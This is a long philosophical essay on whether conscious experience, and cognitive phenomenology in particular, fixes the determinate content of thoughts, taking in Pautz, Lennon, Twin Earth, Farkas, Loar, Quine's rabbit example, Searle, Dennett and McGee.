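The first point is the more doubtful. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, Phillips tries to explain why people with aphantasia do more or less normally on tasks that seem to require imagery. He proposes that many of them can't picture what objects look like but can still imagine where things are. In *Aphantasia reimagined* (2026) he adds that the usual questionnaires miss this ability because they ask about vividness. Someone with this ability might count the windows in a flat by imagining its layout without picturing what the windows look like, and this spatial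 imagery could account for some of what thinking is like. Bence Nanay suggests that other people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* (2025) treats this as an open question, but the possibility matters less to Lennon's argument, since unconscious imagery couldn't be what a conscious thought feels like.

Even if both points are right, they support the existence of cognitive phenomenology more than its power to determine content. Lennon infers from the forum that thoughts of the form "if I do A then B will happen" feel different from thoughts of the form "I will do A and B will happen". But the person who wrote about A and B was only describing how they run through possibilities, not comparing two thoughts. Others called their thinking "very abstract and hard to explain", which doesn't suggest that they notice a separate feeling for each content.

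Lennon also tentatively suggests that the stalemate over introspection arises because opponents of cognitive phenomenology have unusually vivid imagery, which dominates their experience of thinking, while its defenders have little. But if people's experiences of thinking differ that much, a theory that makes content depend on those experiences may seem to deny thoughts to people who plainly have them. In *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, Lennon considers such an objection and argues that the theory can resist it.

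### A thin phenomenology of thought

Some philosophers who believe that consciousness is the source of intentionality find little phenomenology in thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Loar, Mendelovici and David Bourget all hold that the phenomenal character of thinking is too impoverished to constitute every content we might want to attribute to thoughts. They disagree about the remaining contents.

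Loar thinks that much of a thought's content comes from its connections with other mental states, and that the whole network gets its content from states that have theirs because of their phenomenal character. Bourget also thinks that thoughts derive content from such states, but through several mechanisms. Mendelovici argues in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) that, strictly speaking, all intentionality is phenomenal. On her view, we represent other contents only in the looser sense that we ascribe them to ourselves. Someone thinking of a megagon might experience little more than the content "figure with very many sides", but take herself to mean a figure with exactly a million.

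These views easily explain how a man and a woman who both think "That's a megagon" can have different thoughts. Their experiences may be exactly alike, but she connects the word with a thousand sides and he connects it with a million. This doesn't help the determinacy argument, though, because connections and self-ascriptions now determine much of the content that, under its third premise, only cognitive phenomenology could determine.

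Kripke's problem also returns, because the connections we could ever make between thoughts about "+" and other thoughts fit quus₁ as well as plus. The sceptic can also ask what gives a self-ascription its own content. Mendelovici's version has a further problem. If the contents we ascribe to ourselves aren't strictly intentional, then many of our thoughts about megagons, democracy or square roots aren't strictly about those things. Her version preserves the claim that all intentionality comes from consciousness, but gives up much of the determinate content that the argument was meant to explain.

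### Charlie, the baby and Elmer

Pautz argues that even a rich phenomenology of thinking wouldn't determine content. Defenders of such a phenomenology say it is distinct from all sensory phenomenology. Distinct kinds of experience can generally occur in any combination, as any sound can accompany any sight. So if a thought has its own feeling, that feeling should be able to occur with any images, inner speech and dispositions. Pautz describes three such combinations and argues that in each, the feeling doesn't determine the thought's content.

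Charlie has the feeling that, according to Horgan and Tienson, goes with believing that there is a picture on the wall behind him. Everything else about him fits the belief that there is a clock there. The sentence "There is a clock on the wall" runs through his head, and he understands it as we do. If he imagined the wall, he would picture a clock on it, and if someone asked him the time, he would turn round and look. The determination thesis implies that he believes there is a picture behind him, but Pautz thinks he doesn't.

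In the next case, a baby has the feeling of thinking that two plus two equals four for a few seconds, perhaps because someone has altered the relevant part of its brain. Nothing else about the baby changes. Pautz denies that the baby thinks this. To do so, it would need a concept of addition, which requires abilities such as counting.

Horgan and Tienson hold that Elmer has one feeling when he says "There's a rabbit" and a different one when he says "There's an undetached rabbit part". Pautz imagines the two feelings swapped throughout Elmer's life, while all his sensory experiences and dispositions stay the same. The determination thesis implies that when this Elmer says "There's a rabbit", he is thinking that there is an undetached rabbit part. Pautz calls this absurd, because Elmer is looking at the whole animal, uses his sentences exactly as the original Elmer does, and insists that he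 is thinking about the rabbit and not just a part of it.

Charlie's case is less decisive than it looks, because he may have an idle thought about a picture, without words or images, while still believing that there is a clock. It would be odd to say that he believes there is a picture, since beliefs normally affect what people say and do, but people also have idle thoughts that affect nothing. Lennon states the determination thesis in terms of entertaining a content, which allows this answer. Horgan and Tienson can't use it, because they claim that the feeling is enough for belief.

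The baby is a harder case, since even an idle thought about addition seems to require some grasp of addition. Horgan and Tienson once added a requirement that the thinker have a sufficiently rich network of other states. Pautz replies that Charlie and the baby have plenty of other experiences and thoughts. Horgan and Tienson could require the network to include counting, but then the content would depend on the network as well as the feeling.

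Elmer's case matters most to the determinacy argument, because its defenders answer Quine by appealing to the difference between these two feelings. Part of Pautz's evidence is Elmer's protest, which is weak evidence because Elmer would use the same words whichever thought he was having. If the feelings have been swapped throughout his life, they are also swapped in the thought behind his protest. On the determination thesis, that thought is now that he is thinking about a part and not about a whole rabbit, which would be true. His attention to the whole animal is better evidence, but it supports the view that he is thinking about rabbits only if sensory experience helps to fix content, as it does on Pautz's own theory.

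Pautz adds that, on the determination thesis, Elmer could look at a rabbit, say "There's a rabbit", and still think that there was a spaceship in front of him, as long as he had the right feeling. Nothing in his behaviour or sensory experience would reveal this thought.

### Are the cases possible?

Siewert says the baby case is impossible. He holds that the phenomenal characters of thoughts are holistic, which means that nobody can have one in isolation. Pautz objects that Siewert asserts this without explaining it. A functionalist could explain it by identifying the feeling with a complex state that includes being able to count, but defenders of the determinacy argument deny that functional facts fix content.

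Pautz suggests a better reply on their behalf. Some philosophers think that a fundamental physical property such as mass is more than a set of dispositions, but that nothing could have mass without being disposed to do certain things, such as resist a push. Similarly, the feeling of thinking about a picture might be distinct from all images, words and abilities, but still require the right ones. Pautz's versions of Charlie, the baby and Elmer would then be impossible.

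Pautz objects to this reply that the necessary links would be basic principles that nothing explains, on top of those that connect brains with feelings. He also thinks it is unclear exactly what the links would require. For example, if the principle were that nobody could have the feeling of thinking about a picture without being disposed to visualise one, it would need an exception for people with aphantasia, who presumably think about pictures without that disposition. Pautz expects any such principle to be quite vague.

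These are fair complaints about what the reply requires us to accept, but Pautz's assumption that distinct kinds of experience can occur in any combination is also open to doubt. Nobody can see a colour that takes up no space, although seeing a colour isn't the same as seeing a size or a shape. So some distinct features of experience seem to be necessarily linked, and defenders could say the same of thinking and sensation.

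A defender could instead say that Charlie's feeling determines the same content for anyone who has it, but that we can't express this content in ordinary words such as "picture". Pautz answers that we have no reason to believe in such content unless someone can at least indicate what it is. Such content would also be of little use against Quine and Kripke, whose doubts are about whether we think of rabbits and addition.

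### Mad pain and mad thought

Unlike Siewert, Lennon (2025) accepts that the feelings can occur in any combination, and argues that cases like Pautz's are strange but possible. He and Pautz agree that being able to conceive of a case is evidence that it is possible.

Lennon begins with cases that many philosophers accept for sensations. A man might feel hungry without the hunger causing him to do anything. Two people might behave alike although one sees red where the other sees green. Lewis described a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his mind to mathematics. Lennon sees no reason why thoughts should be different. If mad pain is possible, so is mad thought, in which someone's judgment that it is raining disposes him to take off his raincoat. Milder examples occur in real life. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced their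 husband or wife, but often don't report their real spouse missing.

Lennon returns to unsymbolized thoughts and ambiguous sentences to show that thinking can also vary independently of sensory experience. "I hope the food's not too hot for you" sounds the same whether it is about temperature or spice. He thinks that hearing it one way or the other differs only in degree from judging that it is raining while "it's sunny outside" runs through one's head. Pautz also argues that nobody could have our thoughts without ever having had a sensory experience. Lennon answers with Kriegel's example of Zoe, a disembodied thinker with no sensory experience who understands a mathematical proof. He says that humans may need symbols to learn mathematics, but creatures with a very different psychology might not.

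These examples don't fully answer Pautz, who asks whether the feeling would still amount to the same thought if what accompanied it were so strange. Pain is still pain whatever it causes because, on the usual view, how it feels makes it pain. Pautz and Lennon disagree about whether the same is true of the content of a thought. The step from mild cases to extreme ones is also doubtful. A banknote that one shop refuses is still money, but it doesn't follow that a note could be money if nobody had ever accepted one.

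Lennon also uses the cases against Pautz's own theory, on which the correct interpretation makes people largely rational in the light of their experience. Lennon thinks that if Charlie can have a thought that doesn't fit his experience or behaviour at all, theories that build rationality into content must be wrong. But Lewis held such a theory and still accepted mad pain and, as Lennon notes, mad belief. Lewis said the madman is in pain because his state plays the role of pain in people generally, even though it doesn't in him. Charlie might likewise count as thinking about a picture if his state usually plays the role of that thought in other people. His case would then be possible, but his thought would get its content from what the state usually does, not from what it is like.

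## Twin Earth: which content could experience fix?

Pautz and Lennon disagree about whether the feeling of a thought could keep its content if everything else inside the thinker changed. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, instead keeps everything inside the thinker the same and changes her surroundings. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which people there call "water", is a compound other than H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have agreed in everything they believed and felt about "water". Putnam argued that they were nevertheless talking about different liquids.

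Human bodies contain water, so the two women can't be exactly alike inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem with an example about people. Alice lives on Earth, and Twin Alice lives on a distant copy of Earth. Suppose they are alike inside and have always had the same experiences. Each has a brother called Bob and is now thinking "Bob is happy". The table shows when their thoughts are true.

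| Thinker | Only Alice's brother is happy | Only Twin Alice's brother is happy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | true | false |
| Twin Alice | false | true |

Each row describes one woman's wide content, which depends on her surroundings or history. Both rows also follow the same rule, that the thought is true if the person called "Bob" where the thinker lives is happy. The Encyclopedia offers this rule as a simplified account of the narrow content the women share. The rule is a function from the thinker's context to the conditions under which her thought is true.

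The women have the same experience but different wide contents, so experience can't fix wide content by itself. One could reply that their experiences differ because each involves a different man. Clutton and Sandgren test this reply on a simpler case in *A New Puzzle for Phenomenal Intentionality*. Someone sees a hooded man at a bar and judges that he is tall. The man might be her brother or a stranger, and her judgement is about her brother only if he is the man under the hood. It is hard to believe that the man's identity affects what her experience is like, and few defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that it does.

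### What experience could contribute to "rabbit"

"Rabbit" works much as "Bob" does. Suppose the long-eared, hopping animals on Twin Earth evolved separately and aren't rabbits. If someone shipped one to Earth and Alice thought "There's a rabbit", she would be wrong, though Twin Alice could think the same words about the same animal and be right. So what Alice's experience is like doesn't by itself determine that her thought is about rabbits.

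Defenders of the determinacy argument therefore need to specify whether it is about wide or narrow content. If it is about wide content, its conclusion is false, because the animals around Alice help determine what she is thinking about. If it is about narrow content, Twin Earth is no objection, and the premise that physical facts don't fix content becomes easier to defend, because causes outside the body and a history of natural selection can't fix a content that stays the same whatever the surroundings. A physicalist would then have to rely on facts about Alice's brain and dispositions, and perhaps on naturalness.

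But the premise that our thoughts have determinate content then becomes less obvious. It seems obvious to Alice that she is thinking about rabbits, and that is a claim about wide content. It is much less obvious that she and Twin Alice share a definite rule that determines truth conditions from a thinker's surroundings.

Such a rule would answer Quine only if it excluded undetached rabbit parts. Let C be a thinker's context, and let K(C) be the kind of animal she has learned to recognise in C by its ears and hop. K(C) is rabbits for Alice and the other species for Twin Alice. Here are two candidates for the narrow content they share.

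| Candidate | In context C, "rabbit" applies to | In context C, "There's a rabbit" is true if |
|---|---|---|
| Whole animals | members of K(C) | a member of K(C) is at least partly in view |
| Parts | undetached parts of members of K(C) | an undetached part of a member of K(C) is at least partly in view |

The candidates differ in the middle column, since an ear is part of a rabbit but isn't a rabbit. They match in the last column because the whole thought has the same truth conditions on both candidates in every context, as sentences did on Quine's two manuals. If a narrow content is only a function from contexts to truth conditions for whole thoughts, it can't exclude rabbit parts. To exclude them, experience would have to fix the content of each concept separately.

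Experience would also have to fix the concepts of a part and of a single thing, because Quine's second manual reinterprets those along with "rabbit". Horgan, Tienson and Graham allow a statement of narrow truth conditions to use only logical terms, some words for the thinker herself, and words for properties and relations that she can think about without help from her surroundings. To exclude rabbit parts, they need to count being a whole object, or something like it, among those properties. So in the argument's most famous example, experience has to supply the idea of one whole thing, which has little to do with rabbits in particular. White thinks ordinary vision supplies that idea by grouping the parts of a scene. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology would need to explain why vision isn't enough.

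If experience supplies narrow content, it also contributes to wide content. Alice's narrow content could determine that she is thinking about whole animals, which causes alone leave open, and her surroundings could determine which species. Horgan, Tienson and Graham give narrow content and surroundings roughly these roles.

### Is narrow content all there is?

Farkas (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, accepts that experience fixes narrow content and sees no need for any other kind. She complains that if a theory gives thoughts both kinds of content, the narrow kind is hard to express. If "Bob is happy" expresses the wide content of Alice's thought, we need another sentence for the narrow content, and "The person called 'Bob' around here is happy" doesn't quite capture what she is thinking. Horgan, Tienson and Graham admit that there may be no compact way to state narrow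 truth conditions, but they don't regard this as a serious problem.

Farkas's alternative starts with an example, the thought that the inventor of bifocals was a man. This thought is true, and it is about Benjamin Franklin. If his wife Deborah had invented bifocals, the same thought would have been about her, and false. Hardly anyone would say its content would have been different. The content and the facts about who invented bifocals together determine whom the thought is about. Farkas treats "Bob is happy" the same way. The Alices' thoughts have the same content, which the sentence fully expresses, and facts outside that content determine which man each thought is about. Farkas points out that Putnam gave no argument for his assumption that two terms must differ in meaning if they refer to different things.

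She thinks using "the Holy Roman Empire" as a name feels different from using it as a description, and she doesn't treat names as abbreviated descriptions. In her view, a thought with the feel of a name refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain of uses through which the thinker acquired the name, while a thought with the feel of a description refers to whatever fits the description.

The comparison with bifocals isn't perfect. Everyone in the same world who thinks that the inventor of bifocals was a man is right or wrong together. But Alice and Twin Alice live in the same universe, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Farkas accepts that the same content can be true for one thinker and false for another. She compares this to "Chiara is tall", which might be true by Hungarian standards and false by Dutch ones.

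The two sides agree about what the women share and which man each is thinking about, so their dispute is partly about what to call "content". But it also affects what the determinacy argument can achieve. If all content is narrow, experience could fix all of it, yet a thought's fully determinate content could still leave open whether the thought is about rabbits or the animals on Twin Earth. That our thoughts are about definite things is part of what we wanted to explain, and it would no longer count as a matter of content.

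In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt argues that giving one belief two contents can make it contradictory. In his example, Paul thinks that some cat-like creatures are really giant salamanders and that his neighbour has one. Paul sees it and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt Lydia overhears and reports that he believes a cat is in the neighbour's yard. If her report is literally true, then Paul has a single belief with two contents, that a feline mammal is there and that a feline amphibian is. Pitt concludes that such reports are useful but not strictly true.

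This is a good reason to doubt that other people's use of "cat" gives Paul's belief a second content, but it is less effective against Putnam. The claim that Alice's brother is happy doesn't contradict the claim that the person called "Bob" around here is happy, and which species lives near Alice doesn't depend on how anyone uses words.

### Directedness without reference

Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, claims less for experience than Farkas or Pitt do. He imagines looking at a series of what look like identical lemons, thinking "That's yellow" about each, and later learning that some were hallucinations. All the experiences still seemed to point to an object in the same way, though only some had one. Loar calls this feature directedness and thinks it belongs to the experience itself, whereas reference depends on causal and social relations to things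 outside it.

He extends this to kinds. Someone may be able to recognise a certain kind of elm without knowing its name. In another world, trees that looked exactly the same might belong to a different species, and she could have the same concept there, directed in the same way but referring to a different kind.

Loar holds that even the concepts of a physical object and of one thing's being between two others get their reference from outside the mind. We partly understand them by pointing, in perception, to relations "of that general sort". Which relations those are depends on what we are actually seeing. So on his view, experience alone doesn't supply the property of being a whole object, which Horgan, Tienson and Graham need to exclude rabbit parts.

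Loar's theory faces a serious problem when used against Quine, because it says that causes settle what Alice's concept of a whole object refers to, and Quine's alternatives have the same causes. Loar could say that pointing to a whole feels different from pointing to a part, and that this difference determines which one the concept refers to. He would then have to explain why one way of pointing suits whole animals better than their parts, when neither "whole" nor "part" yet refers to anything.

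Sacchi (2021), in *Is so-called Phenomenal Intentionality Real Intentionality?*, accepts that experiences have something like directedness but denies that it is intentionality. She takes intentionality to have two defining features. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, as when the astronomer Le Verrier thought about Vulcan, a planet he wrongly believed existed. And two thoughts can present the same thing in different ways, as a thought about Hesperus and a thought about Phosphorus do with Venus.

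Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that directedness is a property of the thought alone, not a relation to anything. On this view, Le Verrier was thinking "Vulcan-wise", though nothing in the world corresponded to his thought. Sacchi replies that this explanation relies on reference as well as directedness. If we leave reference out, the claim that a thought can be directed without referring becomes the absurd claim that it can be directed without being directed. She concludes that the two features don't belong to directedness itself.

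That conclusion seems too strong. A key can have the right shape for a lock that nobody ever made. We have to mention locks to explain this, but the key's shape doesn't depend on the lock existing. Directedness might be similar. However, we can say exactly which locks a key would open, while nobody has explained what makes an experience fit rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Sacchi also limits her conclusion to a state's being about something, and she allows that a defender might say that having content that can be accurate or inaccurate is enough for intentionality.

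### One witch or two?

Clutton and Sandgren's main puzzle is about thoughts of things that don't exist. Jack and Jill read in a newspaper that a witch is terrorising their village. Jack comes to think she has blighted the mares, and Jill comes to think she has killed the sows. They seem to be thinking about the same witch, but there is no witch, so their surroundings can't make this true in the way that Bob makes it true that Alice's thought is about him.

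Their experiences needn't match either, because Jack may think of the witch as evil while Jill thinks of her as misguided. Perhaps it is enough for the experiences to be similar. Clutton and Sandgren reply with a variation due to Walter Edelberg. Suppose Jack and Jill agree that a witch blighted the mares. Jack thinks she also killed the sows, but Jill blames a second witch for that. Jack's blighter of mares is the same witch as Jill's killer of sows if we go by Jack's beliefs, but not if we go by Jill's. A fixed standard of similarity gives only one answer. Clutton and Sandgren allow that the standard might shift with the context, but nobody has worked out how.

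Farkas's account of names doesn't obviously help, because no chain of uses leads back to a witch. A different rule might apply to names without a bearer, but people often can't tell that a name has no bearer, so they presumably can't work out which rule applies from the feel of using it.

The obvious explanation for why Jack and Jill are thinking about the same witch is that they read the same newspaper. Horgan, Tienson and Graham could count the newspaper as part of the surroundings. Clutton and Sandgren object that experience would then explain little in a case it should explain best, since there is no actual witch, only the way she seems to each of them. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that experience explains everything about what our thoughts are about, but the determinacy argument can survive it. Jack's experience might settle that he is thinking about a witch and not a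 wolf, even if only the newspaper makes her the same witch Jill is thinking about.

### A brain in a vat

Finally, suppose a copy of Alice's brain has always been in a vat, where a computer gives it the same stimulation that Alice's brain gets from her body. The copy has never had contact with an animal. Alice sees a rabbit, and she and the copy both think "There's a rabbit". The theories seem to imply the following.

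| Theory | What the brain's thought shares with Alice's | Is the brain's thought true? |
|---|---|---|
| Horgan, Tienson and Graham | narrow content only | no, because no animal is in view |
| Farkas | all its content | no, for the same reason |
| Loar | directedness | probably neither true nor false, because its concepts don't refer |
| A purely causal theory | no content about rabbits | perhaps, if it is about the computer's signals |

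Many people find it natural to say that a brain in a vat is mistaken about nearly everything around it. This intuition favours the views of Farkas and of Horgan, Tienson and Graham, since a thought can be false only if it sets a condition that the world fails to meet. Loar, who thinks that truth conditions come from outside, has more trouble saying what the brain is wrong about. According to the Encyclopedia, Robert Wilson objects that such intuitions already depend on a theory, so opponents of phenomenal intentionality are likely to reject them.

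Even if the intuition is right, it doesn't show that the shared content is determinate. If nothing makes Alice's concept apply to whole rabbits and not to their parts, the same is true of the brain's concept, and the two thoughts would still match.

It also doesn't show that experience is the source of the content. Farkas imagines a copy of Kripke's brain in a vat that works out the same theory of names. She argues that the difference between names and descriptions must show up in experience, because the brain has no other source of information. But the brain also has all of Kripke's neural connections, and therefore his habits of inference, which could explain why it reaches his conclusions whatever its experience is like. To find out whether experience makes its own difference, we would have to compare two thinkers with identical brains but different experiences, and the brain in the vat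 has the same experience as Kripke.

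## A duplicate who insists that her thoughts are determinate: fact or illusion?

Pautz imagines duplicates who match us physically and in sensory experience but lack cognitive phenomenology. They raise a doubt about whether our thoughts are as determinate as they seem. One of them, a duplicate of Elmer, is out hunting. He sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal and says "Lo, a rabbit." He has hunger pangs and imagines eating rabbit for dinner. The actual Elmer does all this too, but according to Horgan and Graham he also has the feeling of thinking about a rabbit, and so he determinately believes that a rabbit is there. On their view, nothing settles whether his duplicate's belief is about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

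If someone told the duplicate about Quine's problem, he would insist, as Elmer would, that he was thinking about rabbits and not rabbit parts. Horgan and Graham's duplicates would write papers saying that the determinacy of thought is obvious, and by Horgan and Graham's own account, those papers would be mistaken. Pautz concludes that Horgan and Graham have to regard introspection as "highly fallible" on this question, so it can't make the first premise of the determinacy argument certain.

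He also argues that all the evidence, first-person and third-person, suggests that Elmer's thoughts and his duplicate's are equally determinate. This argument is less persuasive. The third-person evidence is the same because Pautz stipulated that it would be. The first-person evidence is the same only if Elmer has no feeling of thinking, or if that feeling isn't evidence of anything. Horgan and Graham deny both.

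### What Horgan and Graham can answer

Defenders of cognitive phenomenology could say that a duplicate without it is impossible. Pautz can't imagine one. He asks you to imagine that a friend says "Let's go to the bar later", and you picture the local bar and ask what time, with every sound, image, emotion and disposition in place but no cognitive phenomenology. He can't imagine this, though he can easily imagine his life without hearing. Strawson suggested to him that he would just be very bored. Pautz replies that someone with all his actual sensations and dispositions wouldn't be bored, and that boredom wouldn't capture the many separate feelings that are supposed to be missing. He takes his failure to imagine the case as evidence that there are no such feelings.

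Horgan and Graham can't easily use this against the duplicates, because they hold that sensory experience and functional facts aren't enough for the determinacy our thoughts have. If these necessitated our cognitive phenomenology, and cognitive phenomenology necessitated our thoughts' contents, then sensory experience and functional facts would be enough.

A better answer is that our conviction has a basis that the duplicates' lacks. A woman standing in her kitchen can know where she is, even though she might be just as sure in a vivid dream. Similarly, Horgan and Graham could say that we are aware of a thought's content in having the thought, whereas the duplicates only say that they are. Philosophers who believe that zombies (creatures physically like us but with no experience) are possible can likewise say that a zombie who complains of toothache is wrong, but that this gives people who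 do have toothache no reason to doubt their pain.

This is a reasonable answer for pain, because a toothache only has to hurt. But under Premise 1, thinking doesn't just have a feel; a thought is also about rabbits and not about their parts. A person could be right about the feel and wrong about what the thought is about. Also, the duplicates' brains produce the same words as ours without cognitive phenomenology. So Horgan and Graham may be entitled to trust their own awareness, but a doubter gets little evidence from their statement that determinacy is obvious, since they would have said it even without cognitive phenomenology.

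### Searle's own case

Searle's 1987 argument starts from his view that each of us knows the difference between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage, and it doesn't depend on a feeling of thinking. He therefore treats Quine's reasoning as a reductio ad absurdum of behaviourism, which means that it refutes behaviourism by deriving something absurd from it.

If the argument is sound, it supports premise 1 but not premise 2. Someone who thinks that the brain's wiring or its biological functions fix content can agree with Searle that behaviour isn't enough. The argument also depends on Searle's claim to know the difference, and his duplicate would make the same claim.

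Searle also charges that Quine's thesis undermines itself. If it were true, he writes, "we would not even be able to understand its formulation". To follow the claim that no fact decides between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", we have to grasp a difference in meaning between the two English expressions. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, says he once held this objection. McGinn, in *Indeterminacy*, makes the related observation that the argument assumes a rabbit is a different thing from an undetached rabbit part.

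But Quine can accept that the expressions "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differ. English speakers agree that a rabbit's ear is an undetached rabbit part and deny that it is a rabbit, so the difference shows up in their behaviour. A reinterpretation that kept all our sentences true would have to preserve this difference, but it could change which things each expression applies to. McGinn's *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* describes a version of the doctrine on which the meanings themselves are definite and the only thing indeterminate is which of them a word expresses.

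The charge is harder to answer when someone denies that any thought has determinate content. If she is right, her own thought has none either, so it is fair to ask what she has denied. She can reply that "Every word is a little vague" applies to the word "vague" and could still be true. If her claim has several candidate contents and all of them are true, it doesn't matter that nothing decides between them. Quine's alternative interpretations preserve the truth of whole sentences, so they would allow this. But if nothing ruled out even interpreting her as giving a recipe, she wouldn't have denied anything. The charge therefore limits how much indeterminacy anyone can consistently assert, but it doesn't show that there is none.

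### Taking the mother tongue at face value

Quine's own answer is that reference is relative to a background language. He thought that asking what a word refers to without specifying a background language is incomplete, like asking how fast a ship is moving without saying relative to what. George (2014), in *Quine’s Indeterminacy*, contrasts reference with fatherhood. "This man is the father of that child" reports a natural relation that holds whether or not we know about it. But for Quine, "Smith's word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" means only that a good translation manual pairs Smith's word with ours. If another manual is equally good, no further fact makes one of them the correct one.

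Quine also insisted that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. He seems to be making an exception for himself, since he would say that Smith's word could be taken to refer to something else, even though Smith speaks English exactly as he does. George replies that Quine claims no special insight into his own words, because Smith could say the same things with the roles reversed. Quine needs no translation within his own language, where it is trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they are", as he put it. If he reinterpreted his old word "rabbit" as referring to cabbages, he would do so in a language whose word "cabbage" he took at face value, so he can't reinterpret every language at once.

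Searle objected that a behaviourist isn't entitled to say that words have a face value beyond behaviour. He wrote that on Quine's premises "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy". Gregory answers that taking words at face value is only the habit of translating each word into itself, which is quick and nearly always works. A hunter whose friend asks him to spear a couple of rabbits doesn't ask whether she means rabbit stages. On this view, when Searle introspects, he finds his own disposition to translate in the easiest way.

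George distinguishes the relativity of reference from its indeterminacy, which Quine conflated. Reference might be relative to a translation manual even if only one manual fitted the evidence, so relativity doesn't imply indeterminacy. George also thinks Quine assumed the relativity more than he defended it. So someone who thinks reference is a natural relation like fatherhood, as most causal theorists do, can grant that Quine's position is consistent and still see no reason to adopt it.

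George finds a different problem in Quine's evidence, which consists of what speakers assent to and dissent from. Quine required assent to be publicly observable, so it couldn't be a private act of agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in certain muscle fibres, but George points out that we can seldom observe those outside an operating room. If the linguist can recognise assent only by recognising that the speaker thinks a sentence is true, her evidence already includes facts about what someone thinks. Quine would then find it harder to exclude what Searle knows about his own thoughts.

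### An American coin machine in Panama

Dennett reached a similar conclusion about minds by thinking about a drinks machine. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a device built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts it into a state he calls Q, and the customer gets a drink. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboa coins affect it in the same way, and its new owners use it to detect those. The mechanism hasn't changed, but we would now describe its mistakes differently.

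| What puts the machine into state Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| American quarter | right | wrong |
| Quarter-balboa | wrong | right |
| Worthless metal disc | wrong | wrong |

According to Dennett, whether it was a mistake to accept the first quarter-balboa on the first day in Panama depends only on what people built the machine for and what they now want it for. If those facts leave the question open, no deeper fact about what Q really represents will settle it.

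Dennett holds that the same is true of us, with natural selection in place of the owners. He describes a person as a product of natural selection "whose intentionality is thus derivative and hence potentially indeterminate". Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, quotes this and says he doesn't know what justifies the "hence". Bennett seems right to be puzzled. A copy of a portrait of Anna gets its content from the original, but it is just as definitely a portrait of Anna. If natural selection leaves the content of a frog's state indeterminate, that is because it favoured the state under two descriptions at once, not simply because the content is derived.

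Bennett also rejects the idea that a creature can have beliefs only because of what it evolved for. People attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone had heard of evolution, and he thinks that whether a creature has beliefs depends on how it would behave in a range of environments. In his view, we should attribute beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. An animal that gets food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, meets this condition, but one that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't, because the chemical explains everything it does.

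By that standard, the coin machine seems like the animal with the tentacles. It has one response to one kind of stimulus, so there is little reason to think it has any thoughts about coins. A woman who moved to Panama could read the lettering on a strange coin and discover that it wasn't a quarter. Her beliefs about money could therefore be more determinate than the machine's state, even if nobody had selected them for anything.

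Dennett could answer that there is no lettering she could read to find out whether she is thinking of rabbits or rabbit stages. Bennett agrees with him that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, no hidden fact makes one answer right. Bennett thinks there is some indeterminacy of this kind but says he has no idea how much.

### Why "rabbit" obviously refers to rabbits

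If Quine or Dennett is right, we need to explain why our thoughts seem so definite. In *Inscrutability and its Discontents*, McGee (2005) accepts that reference is inscrutable, but he also thinks nothing could be more obvious to English speakers than that they use "rabbit" to talk about rabbits. He reconciles the two with a disquotational view of reference in one's own language, on which a speaker says what a word refers to by repeating it without the quotation marks, as in "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits". This sentence wouldn't help a foreigner learn the word. Like the thought "I am thinking about rabbits", it is true on every interpretation that treats the speaker's words uniformly, so it can't reveal a rival interpretation.

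The same reasoning explains a stronger conviction. Suppose three interpretations fit everything about Elmer's duplicate, and each gives "refers" a meaning that suits its reading of "rabbit". On each interpretation, "rabbit" refers to exactly one kind of thing. So when he says "My word 'rabbit' refers to exactly one kind of thing", he is right on all three. But he would be wrong to say that only one interpretation fits. The two claims are easy to confuse, and someone who finds the first obvious may think she finds the second obvious too.

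This complicates Pautz's argument a little. If the duplicates mean only that each of their thoughts is about one kind of thing, they may be right, and their introspection hasn't misled them. But then Horgan and Graham may also be convinced only of that, and their conviction wouldn't support premise 1.

We can test the explanation on a case where determinacy fails for ordinary reasons. A girl thinks one black cat visits her garden, and she calls it Smudge. In fact two cats visit, and she has seen each about equally often. She would say with complete confidence that "Smudge" refers to Smudge and that Smudge is one particular cat, but nothing seems to settle which cat she means. So people can be sure that a word has a definite reference when it doesn't, as the explanation predicts.

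The girl would change her mind as soon as someone showed her both cats. Many people who learn about rabbit stages don't change theirs, including Searle, who understood Quine's argument well. The disquotational explanation shows why he could keep saying that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but it doesn't fully explain why someone who understands that explanation still feels that the other interpretations are wrong. The persistence of this feeling is the best evidence that the conviction has another source, but it is far from conclusive. Some illusions persist after people understand them, as when two lines of equal length still look unequal. The other source might also be something the duplicates share with us, such as visual attention to whole animals.

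The disquotational explanation does not show that our thoughts are indeterminate either. "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" would also be true, and just as obvious, if only one interpretation fitted.

### How much determinacy does the argument need?

Hardly anyone can claim that thoughts are determinate in every respect. McGee cites Peter Unger's "Problem of the Many", which we can apply to a moulting rabbit. One collection of atoms includes a loose hair and another leaves it out, and both seem equally good candidates for being the rabbit. Because the rabbit has many loose hairs, there are an enormous number of such candidates. Nobody's thought picks out just one of them, and it is hard to believe that a feeling of thinking about rabbits does so either. Yet this is no reason to stop saying that people think about rabbits.

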